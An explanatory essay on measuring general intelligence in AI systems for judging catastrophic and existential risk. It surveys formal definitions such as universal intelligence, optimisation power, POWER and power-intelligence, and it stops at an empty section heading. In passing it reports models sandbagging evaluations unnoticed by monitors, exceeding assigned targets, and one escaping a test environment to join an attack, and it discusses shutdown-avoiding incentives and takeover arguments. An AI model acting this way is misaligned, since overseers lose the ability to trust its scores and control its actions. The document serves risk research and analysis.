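# Measuring general intelligence in AI systems to judge existential risk

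## What a measure of intelligence would have to tell us about catastrophic risk

Arguments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often start from how intelligent AI systems are or will soon be. People who think the danger is close point to systems that match experts at mathematics or programming, while those who think it is remote reply that the same systems lack abilities that a cat has. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, for instance, argues for working mostly on other problems, partly on the grounds that AI firms are not very close to a general intelligence that could threaten people.

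Using intelligence to judge catastrophic risk requires a measure of intelligence that helps predict danger, and it is not obvious that one exists. Psychologists have tested human intelligence since 1905, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a scale for comparing schoolchildren and finding those who needed extra help. Judging catastrophic risk requires a test of what a machine could bring about in the world, which is much harder to measure.

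### Basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The clearest example is an engineered pandemic that left no survivors, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, whether or not humanity could recover. A cyber-attack that cut off a continent's electricity for a winter would be a catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt everything within ten years. Evidence that an AI system could help with such an attack is directly relevant to catastrophic risk, but relating it to existential risk requires further assumptions about what would happen after the attack.

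Capability is what a system can do when it has a suitable set-up and instructions to do its best. A model that can write working code to break into a web browser has that capability even if it refuses to do so for ordinary users. Propensity is what a system tends to do. OpenAI tests this by giving its models hard or impossible tasks and watching whether they go beyond the assigned target to finish them. According to *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, a report on the Israeli news site ynet, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases with the usual safeguards off, and its more capable successor GPT-6 Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures, from situations it chose, but they illustrate why we can't infer a model's propensities from its capability score.

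Generality is the range of tasks and environments in which a system performs well. It is separate from the level of performance, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely produce coherent text.

Agency means choosing and carrying out actions in pursuit of a goal, and changing plans when obstacles arise. A system that tries to book a tennis court, finds the slot taken and looks for another shows a little agency.

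Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, such as one that could do a firm's accounts and draft its contracts as well as the staff do, but definitions differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this definition into two requirements, breadth and autonomy. The definition gives no way to measure either. *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, notes that it also leaves open which humans and tasks to use for the comparison, and how to classify a system that outperforms people only on short tasks.

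### The argument from intelligence to danger

The common argument has three steps:

1. AI systems will become more intelligent than people.
2. Intelligence gives power, meaning the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against the wishes of others.
3. So systems with badly chosen aims could take control away from people.

The best-known early source for the idea of an "intelligence explosion" is a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until human intelligence was left far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it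 was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wide public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* carefully states the last step of the argument, which is that if superhuman systems pursue goals and those goals are bad, then such systems, in the numbers and at the strength that can be expected, could take control of the future from humans. They might do this through exceptional skill at designing technology and strategic scheming, or might first gain that skill by improving themselves.

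Good and Bostrom both define their machine by comparing its intellectual performance with that of people. Step 1 concerns this comparison, which a test can at least attempt. Step 2 concerns effects in the world, which also depend on money, access and other people's resistance. Step 3 concerns the system's aims, which are part of its propensities. A test could therefore settle step 1 completely without strengthening or weakening the rest of the argument. Critics dispute the later steps. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel objects more broadly that the classic versions rely on fuzzy concepts, including general intelligence.

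### What makes a test informative

Psychologists judge a test by its construct validity and its predictive validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. If the written part of a driving test uses such difficult language that good drivers who read poorly fail it, the test is partly measuring reading. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts the outcome that matters, which for a driving test is crashes. An examiner can check it by following new drivers for a few years and seeing whether those with high marks crash less.

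A test can forecast an outcome without measuring the skill it is meant to measure. If people with high marks on a written driving test crash less only because cautious people revise harder, the marks forecast safety without measuring driving skill. The forecast would fail as soon as a driving school taught reckless pupils to memorise the answers. Similarly, scores in competition mathematics may have risen alongside dangerous skills for years because AI developers improved both at once, and the link would break if one developer trained for mathematics alone.

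For catastrophic risk, predictive validity is the harder of the two to establish. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale defined above, so there are no outcomes to compare the scores with. Researchers have to use proxies, such as simulated attacks and smaller real incidents, and argue that these resemble an actual catastrophe. Developers also replace their models within months, which leaves little time to check whether a model's scores predict its later behavior.

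### Five requirements

A measure for judging risk should meet at least five requirements, which follow from the argument and the two kinds of validity above.

To indicate catastrophic risk, a measure of intelligence has to track the abilities that could cause harm. Two systems could have the same average score over a hundred tasks even if one is mediocre at all of them and the other is hopeless at ninety and superb at ten. If those ten include finding software flaws and planning laboratory work, the second system could be more dangerous, but the average wouldn't show it. The textbook chapter *Intelligence* uses invented figures to make a related point. It says that a system at 90% performance on 30% of tasks may need different safeguards from one at 60% on 70% of tasks, and that some combinations of abilities might be dangerous well before a system reaches human level on most tasks.

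The measure must also be able to distinguish between systems as they improve. AI systems quickly reach the maximum score on many tests. Astra has already scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building software exploits, according to Business Standard, so a successor twice as skilled could score no higher. This limit is a problem for any scale that stops at human performance, because Good's argument is about what happens above that level.

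A third requirement is that the measure cover the model together with its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The harness can change the result a great deal. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same set of unfamiliar puzzle games, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning the harness let it keep. Which figure is right depends on the purpose. An evaluator who is comparing two companies' models wants the same plain harness for both, but one who is judging danger wants the best harness that a determined user could build, and may not know what that is.

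The measure also has to be hard to game and hard to underperform on deliberately. Human intelligence tests assume that candidates try their best and have not seen the questions. A developer can inflate a model's score by training it on material close to the test, and a model can lower its own score by doing worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to ynet, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra sometimes did this without monitoring systems noticing. Sandbagging is probably the worse problem for judging risk, since a deflated score causes false reassurance while an inflated one causes needless alarm. Commercial incentives may also favour low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because a company gains from a high score in mathematics but from a low one on a test of help with weapons.

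Finally, the warning has to come early enough for someone to act on it. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model's cyber skills could reach the company's "critical" threshold, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. But in July 2026 a different OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity only days later, according to *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* in the Swiss newspaper Blick. A warning timed to the release would have come too late in that case, because OpenAI needed it before running the model with tools.

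It is hard to meet both the first and last requirements. A test that closely resembles the harmful act, such as a full simulated attack, provides the most information about harm, but by the time a system passes it, the ability already exists. A broad index of ability may rise years before any particular danger appears, but people can more easily disagree about what the rise means.

### Capabilities in place of intelligence

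The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2023), in *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence*, advises people to say "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence" when discussing catastrophic risk. She observes that people associate intelligence with being human, alive or conscious, none of which a machine needs to do harm, and that they dismiss each new achievement as not "true" intelligence. The word also makes people think of skill at mathematics more than skill at politics, although manipulation and deception are closer to what would let a system overpower people. She adds that the word is linked to harmful ideologies and tends to become a mythical ideal that no actual system could meet.

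The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated the motion that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks, and much of the discussion was about what counts as intelligence. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* recounts Mitchell's argument that a machine must understand what people mean by incomplete instructions to be truly intelligent. Under this definition, a powerful machine that misreads its instructions with terrible results is unintelligent, but it does just as much harm.

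Krakovna restates the risk argument without the word "intelligence". She argues that the world is on track to build generally capable systems within a few decades, and that such systems are likely to outcompete or overpower people. To support the second claim, she argues that humans drove other species to extinction because they had language and could develop technology, even though some animals may be more intelligent than humans in certain respects. She does not want to drop the word altogether, and thinks it may still be useful for researchers who build or study AI to ask how much real understanding a system has. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) discusses "prepotent AI", a term that names the danger more directly. The researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger coined it for technology whose deployment would transform humanity's habitat at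 least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop.

Readers of Krakovna's post questioned this advice. If capabilities are separate, it is unclear why anyone would build a system that is good at deception. Nobody may need to intend it, because training a system to be broadly useful may produce the skill as a by-product. But that explanation assumes something general behind the separate skills, which is roughly what people meant by intelligence in the first place. Another reader wanted to keep phrases such as "cognitive ability" for this reason, and because the strength of a robot arm is a capability too. Krakovna expects long-term planning, scientific research, manipulation and the other capabilities to grow together, though the post contains no measurements to show it. If she is right, a general score would give some information about dangerous abilities that nobody has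 tested. If the abilities develop separately, each one needs its own test.

Her advice therefore seems sound as a rule for discussion, and it leaves open whether a general measure is worth having.

### The claims of September 2026

The question of what would count as a test became practical when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) also quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He came closest to a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he asked for a system that can learn from its user and adapt to the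 user's needs, but he did not specify how well it must do so. He said in the same interview that the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the next one.

Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He had first made that claim in March, when he accepted an interviewer's definition of AGI as an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. He then pointed out that the definition did not require the company to last, as Jacobs (2026) recounts in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*. In August he called the milestone senseless. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points to his commercial interest.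 OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, test or threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and researchers have no generally accepted test. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier set ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. By Marcus's count, Astra manages one or two. But Musser notes that AGI arrived several years ago on some older definitions, so Brockman and Huang may be right under some definitions and wrong under others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the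 launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

A narrower announcement from the same week was more useful for judging risk. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Outsiders can dispute whether Astra can do this, because the claim specifies an ability, a kind of target and a degree of independence. Because of the classification, OpenAI also limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers.

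## Formal definitions of intelligence and of power

Anyone who writes intelligence as an equation has to state which tasks count, how much each one counts and what success is, so readers can see what the equation leaves out. The executives who announced AGI in September 2026 did not have to do this. Five such definitions bear on catastrophic risk: universal intelligence, optimisation power, skill-acquisition efficiency, POWER and power-intelligence. None is a ready-made test for a current AI system, because each needs either a quantity that evaluators can only estimate or a list of outcomes that nobody could draw up for the real world. They are still useful because they show how much evaluators must assume before they can use a single number to judge danger.

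### Reward in every possible environment

The best-known formula for intelligence comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts with the informal definition that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expresses each part mathematically.

At each turn, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. But if the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards to convey the goal because explaining it in words requires language,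 which dogs and cats lack, though a trainer can still teach them tricks by giving them treats.

An agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter first considered discounting, which means counting later rewards for less. But if each round counts for 5% less than the one before, the agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and for any such limit there is a task that needs a longer plan. They instead admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The score is then

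Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's value in that environment, and the sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.

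The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that favour simple explanations to score higher on their measure too.

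The weights can give a specialist a higher score than a more broadly capable agent. Suppose only three environments exist: a guessing game of 2 bits, a maze of 4 bits and a market of 8 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the guessing game and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25. A broader agent that earns 0.5 in the guessing game and 1 in both the maze and the market scores 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.0039, or about 0.19.

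If the guessing game instead takes 8 bits and the market 2, the specialist's score falls to about 0.004 and the broader agent's rises to about 0.31. This is closer to the case Legg and Hutter had in mind. They discuss Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which was superb at a fairly complex game but could do nothing else. It scores very low under their formula, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward before.

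The formula also rewards planning. In another of their games, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward will mostly rest, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb. Agents that use a longer history or look further ahead therefore tend to score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, is at the top of the scale. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen so far and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, but its score is far above any human's, so the scale would still distinguish between systems that had passed human level.

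The measure does worse as an indicator of danger. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is roughly the information in a dozen typed characters, and any realistic model of a power grid or a virology laboratory would need far more. A system that excelled at attacking power grids but failed at everything else would therefore, like Deep Blue, score close to zero.

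The score also doesn't measure what the agent would do if nobody set its rewards. It adds up success over all possible goals, harmless and harmful, so it measures capability but not propensity. An environment can contain other agents, but only the tested agent's reward counts, so an agent that earned its reward by ruining the others would score the same as one that earned the same reward by trading with them.

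The harness matters here too, because an evaluator has to specify whether π includes it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of a whole deployment, not of the model alone. On that view, the same model would need a separate score for each product that uses it.

### The choice of a reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter did not think this mattered much. Switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other, and they expected this number to be small for reasonable machines.

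In the intelligence score, though, those bits are in an exponent. In the three-environment example, a difference of 6 bits changed the weight of the guessing game by a factor of 64, which was enough to reverse the ranking. A machine on which "market" is a two-bit program is odd, but the definition allows it.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In its simplest case, the agent's first action determines whether it receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending only on its first move, so an otherwise brilliant agent can score close to zero.

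A subtler construction starts from any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to this policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If the machine gives that environment enough weight, even a perfect agent will keep to the policy, and the policy's score can be made arbitrarily close to the maximum. So there is a machine on which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent behavior. Conversely, a version of AIXI built around one machine can score close to the minimum when judged using another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

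Leike and Hutter deliberately chose problematic machines, which they call unnatural. Their results do not show that two sensible choices of machine would lead to different rankings of Deep Blue and a general learner. But nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are sensible. In 2010, Markus Müller studied how easily machines can imitate each other, hoping to find a natural choice, but the mathematics did not single one out. Another idea is to accept only machines that a short program can translate to and from a trusted machine, but Leike and Hutter note that this still requires choosing the trusted machine.

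Hibbard (2008) had already shown that the measure is biased unless the reference machine is constrained, and proved a "no free lunch" result for a version with finite machines. In results of this type, no method beats any other on average if all problems count equally, so some unequal weighting is unavoidable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If that objection is right, finding a natural machine would not help, because the preference for simple environments would still be unjustified.

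The measure is also hard to apply in practice because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly. A computer can improve its estimate by searching for shorter descriptions of an environment, but in general it can never confirm that it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as computable only asymptotically and say that it is not straightforward to build a test from it. They used sampling to approximate it. They fixed one simple reference machine, generated random programs for it, treated each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent collected over a limited number of rounds. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so simpler environments automatically get more weight. This gives a usable way to compare simple learning programs, but it requires choosing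 one reference machine, and Leike and Hutter showed that this choice matters.

Any overall score for AI systems has the same issue, even if it doesn't use Kolmogorov complexity. Someone has to decide how much chess counts relative to chemistry, and a mathematical formula can make that decision harder to notice. For judging risk, the weights should probably depend on how much harm each ability could do, rather than on simplicity.

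### How small a target the agent hits

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took another approach in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. He started from the idea that a powerful intelligence steers the world towards outcomes that it prefers. The smaller the target it hits, compared with everything that could have happened, the more optimisation it has done:

bits of optimisation = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

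If an agent brings about the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes, the fraction is 1/1024, which counts as 10 bits. Reaching an outcome in the best half counts as 1 bit, and reaching one in roughly the best millionth counts as 20 bits. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so solving one counts as about 65 bits.

To calculate this number, an evaluator needs two things that are hard to get outside a game. One is a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which compares several such proposals, calls this a default distribution and interprets it either as what we would expect if we did not act or as what would follow from some default action. The result can depend heavily on the baseline. For example, if the evaluator divides the conceivable temperatures into 64 equally likely bands, a thermostat that keeps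 a room in the band around 20 degrees scores 6 bits. On a mild day, when the room would have been in that band half the time anyway, the same result scores 1 bit.

The evaluator also needs the agent's preference order, a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. This is easy to identify for a chess program. But if the evaluator infers the ranking only from what happened, anything can look like a powerful optimiser. A stone at the bottom of a ditch has hit a tiny target if we assume it preferred that exact spot. The evaluator needs other evidence for the preferences, such as the same outcome recurring after someone puts obstacles in the way.

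A single success is also weak evidence because it may be luck. The winner of a lottery with 16 million tickets gets about 24 bits for that outcome without any skill. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by using expected reward. They imagine a man who points to twenty $10 notes one by one and hands over each note if the player says "yes". The player does not know that the man will shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round. A dim player who has not noticed that "yes" earns money might say "no" in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard "yes" as the intelligent answer, given what the player knows, whereas Yudkowsky's count for that single game would favour the survivor.

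A reader of *measuring optimization power* asked whether playing checkers takes any optimisation power at all, since a program can now play provably correct checkers mechanically from the opening position. The objection seems right that the bits don't measure how impressive the process is. This is mainly a problem for prediction, because the bits a program achieves at checkers don't indicate what it could do in another field. It matters less for judging danger, because a mechanical procedure that reliably produces a disaster is as harmful as an ingenious one. Yudkowsky saw intelligence as steering outcomes efficiently across many domains, and thought that one should take into account the resources an agent uses.

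Optimisation power is closer than universal intelligence to the second step of the risk argument, from intelligence to power. But the number of bits doesn't measure how much is at stake. Solving a Rubik's Cube counts as 65 bits and harms nobody, while tipping an evenly balanced crisis into war counts as only one. The measure ranks outcomes by the agent's preferences without recording how much better one is than another, and it leaves out how those outcomes affect people.

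### Learning as opposed to stored skill

A lookup table, which lists situations and the action to take in each, can do very well on Legg and Hutter's measure. Leike and Hutter point out that one could come arbitrarily close to the top score by memorising what AIXI would do in a large enough number of early rounds, because discounting makes later rewards hardly count. Such a table learns nothing, whereas Legg and Hutter say that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn quickly, and that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience more than intelligence. Yet their formula adds up rewards regardless of whether the agent learned how to earn them or had the answers from the start.

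The AI researcher François Chollet made this difference the centre of his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. In simplified notation,

intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ q × G ÷ (P + E) ]

For each task, θ is the skill level the system has to reach and w is the value the evaluator puts on the task. The sum runs over the courses of training that would bring the system to this level, and q is the probability of each. P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E for experience, the relevant information it took in during training. G is the generalisation difficulty, which is high when a solution that works on the training material helps little in later situations. Chollet defines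 these quantities through the lengths of programs, so, like Kolmogorov complexity, they cannot be calculated exactly.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so its efficiency is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second has priors of 0.5 and needs experience of 0.7, so its efficiency is 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.5. A test of playing strength would rate them equal, but on Chollet's definition the first is four times as efficient.

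Chollet separates learning from stored skill because developers can produce skill at almost any fixed task by writing the solution into the program, or by training the system on so many examples that hardly anything in the test is new. A high score then reflects the developers' knowledge or the amount of data, and is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar problem. Chollet also argues that a fair comparison between machines and people should control for the prior knowledge each has. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles with this in mind, so they require only basic notions such as objects and counting.

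The definition concerns how a system would cope with something new, which is relevant to danger. Defenders change their passwords, patch their software and disconnect machines, so an attacker that can only repeat stored tricks will soon run out of ones that work. A system that learns quickly could also pick up a dangerous skill after evaluators have finished testing it, so high learning efficiency may give earlier warning than any test of the skill itself.

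But stored skill can also do harm. A model that learned a lot of virology from an enormous library, very inefficiently by Chollet's standard, could still help someone make a pathogen. Dividing by priors and experience is sensible for understanding intelligence, but it removes much of what matters for judging the present danger from a system. A risk assessment would need separate figures for skill and learning efficiency. It would also need information on goals, since Chollet's evaluator sets the tasks and nothing in the formula depends on what the system would choose to do by itself.

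### The value of a position

Universal intelligence and skill-acquisition efficiency both describe a system's abilities. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a measure in 2021 that describes the situation an agent is in. They call it POWER, in capitals to separate it from the everyday word, and it is the average value that an agent could obtain from a given state over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [ V*(s, R) − R(s) ]

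The state is s, and R is a reward function, which represents a goal by assigning a reward to every state. V*(s, R) is the highest total reward that an agent starting in s could get under R, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent already has it. The fraction at the front rescales the result so that it stays comparable when γ changes.

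A model with four rooms illustrates this. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads through a corridor to one room, and the right path leads through a hall to any one of three rooms. Both paths take equally long, the agent stays forever in the room it enters, and each room has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. From the corridor, the agent gets the single room's reward, which is 0.5 on average. From the hall, it can take the best of three rewards, which is 0.75 on average. So the corridor has a POWER of 0.5 and the hall 0.75. The best of the four rooms is on the right in three cases out of four, so an agent that chooses perfectly goes right for three-quarters of the possible goals.

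Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, the optimal policy for most reward functions tends to keep more options open. Being switched off, like the corridor, leaves only one future, so most goals give a perfect agent a reason to avoid it. This is a formal version of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

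In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the leading theorems of this type face five challenges. He writes about how people use the theorems to argue for existential risk. Many further steps would be needed to get from an agent going right at a fork to an agent disempowering humanity.

One gap in the argument is that "most reward functions" counts all the goals in a mathematical set, but developers don't choose goals at random. If they train an agent to want the room on the left, it will go left, and the three-quarters figure doesn't help predict its behavior. Defenders of the theorems can answer that training is imprecise, so nobody knows which goal an agent ends up with, and the count over possible goals then gives some basis for a guess. How strong a basis depends on how far training narrows the possible goals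 in real systems, which the theorems can't settle.

Another gap is that the 2021 results describe optimal agents, and no trained system is optimal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the results to many other ways of making decisions, which weakens this objection. The objection about scale seems harder to answer. Preferring three options to one is a very mild form of power-seeking, while an argument for existential risk has to show that agents would take control from everyone else, despite resistance and whatever the consequences. Thorstad's challenge therefore doesn't dispute the mathematics as a description of incentives in a model, but it casts doubt on reading it as a forecast.

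POWER is unsuitable for ranking AI systems because it assumes perfect play, so a skilled agent and an unskilled one in the same position have the same POWER. It would be more useful for comparing positions. An agent with a bank account, a copy of its own files and permission to rent servers has more futures open to it than the same agent in a sealed test machine, which is relevant to deciding what access to give it. The basic definition also treats other agents as part of the environment. Turner and Jacob Stavrianos have studied POWER in Bayesian games, where several players act with incomplete information about one another, but this is a limited setting.

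### Influence over other agents

Philosophers distinguish power to do something from power over somebody. A castaway alone on a fertile island has plenty of power to do things but no power over anyone. Fears of an AI takeover are largely about power over people, and *Defining dangerous AI* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025) proposes a measure centred on other agents.

The article argues that the usual concept of AGI may be a poor way to identify the systems that pose the greatest risks, because it leaves out how an agent's abilities and strategies could change when it deals with many other agents. For example, a system might negotiate excellent deals in a test against a scripted opponent but do badly against experienced negotiators who know its habits. Or it might do far better in a real market, where it can play rivals off against one another. A score on separate tasks would not reveal its influence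 in either case. The AGI label can also miss a system with a modest range of abilities that controls something everyone else needs.

The article's alternative is "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence over a class of multi-agent environments that resemble one another. By analogy with Legg and Hutter's sum, one could write a measure of this kind as

PI(π) = Σ w(μ) × I(π, μ), for all μ in C

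where C is the class of similar environments, w(μ) is the weight of each one, and I(π, μ) is the influence that agent π could have in it. For a trading system, C might contain electricity markets with different numbers of firms and different rules. The restriction to a class avoids the demand that an agent should be good at everything, and it keeps the simplest environments from swamping the complex ones. In exchange the evaluator has to say which environments are similar enough to belong together.

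The article also examines relations between agents, including competition, dependence and complementarity. It calls an AI dangerous when high power-intelligence coincides with relations that might give it an incentive to harm others, so high power-intelligence alone is not sufficient. For example, a system might run a country's electricity network and rely on human engineers to repair its hardware. While it depends on them, harming the engineers would harm its own prospects. If robots take over the repairs, the system loses this reason not to harm the engineers, though its abilities haven't changed. If it then has to compete with towns for scarce electricity, it may have a reason to cut them off. No test of the system by itself would detect the difference between these situations.

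This is the only one of the five definitions that includes a reason to do harm. The article argues that its concept is more informative for risk assessors than either AGI or the "power-seeking" intelligence found in the literature. That seems correct about what to look at, but influence is harder to measure than reward because an evaluator has to know what the other agents would have done otherwise. This is the baseline problem of optimisation power with many more variables. The choice of C also raises the weighting problem again, and an unprecedented situation, such as the first AI system able to copy itself across thousands of companies, may not resemble any class that evaluators have studied. Systems can also do harm without an incentive. A powerful system that misread an instruction and shut down a hospital's electricity would seem to fall outside the definition unless its relations with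 people also gave it some reason to hurt them.

The table sets out how far each definition includes generality, agency and other agents.

| Definition | Generality | Agency | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Yes, over all computable environments, with most weight on simple ones | Yes, the agent acts for reward and planning raises its score | Only as part of an environment |
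| Optimisation power | No, it covers one set of outcomes at a time | Partly, it counts success in reaching preferred outcomes but ignores how the agent got there | No |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Yes, over the tasks that the evaluator selects | No, the evaluator sets the goals | Only if a task includes them |
| POWER | Partly, it covers many goals in one environment | It assumes a perfect agent | Not in the basic version |
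| Power-intelligence | Partly, it covers a class of similar environments | Yes, through the agent's strategies | Yes |

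## The argument over whether intelligence makes a system dangerous

A machine could score highly on most of the formal definitions of intelligence without threatening anyone. People who expect intelligent machines to be dangerous often argue from human history instead. They argue that humans came to dominate other animals because they were more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans could come to dominate humans. Critics dispute this account of where power comes from, and they also disagree with each other about it.

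### The argument from human dominance

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people do about forests and hunting. Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the prospect that people could end up in the same position with AI, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls the reasoning behind it the "second species argument". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a version with chimpanzees. According to this argument, chimpanzees should have been careful if they could have chosen whether to build humans, and people should likewise be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves.

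Carlsmith finds this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Katja Grace, who wrote the counterarguments for AI Impacts, makes a similar point about elephants and gnats. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't reliably give one species control over another. Perhaps humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not, such as language, but then anyone making the argument has to identify the threshold and show that machines would cross it too.

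Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, while people can control much of how they build AI systems. The comparison with apes can't show whether people will control it well enough.

The argument also assumes that machines could become much more intelligent than people. Carlsmith believes this partly for physical reasons. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. A brain also has to fit inside a skull. These differences make it unlikely that human ability is near a hard limit, but they don't show how much a faster mind would achieve. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and Grace suspects that AI couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic.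 She guesses that AI could far exceed human performance in the tasks that matter for power, but calls this an open question.

### Knowledge, cooperation and authority

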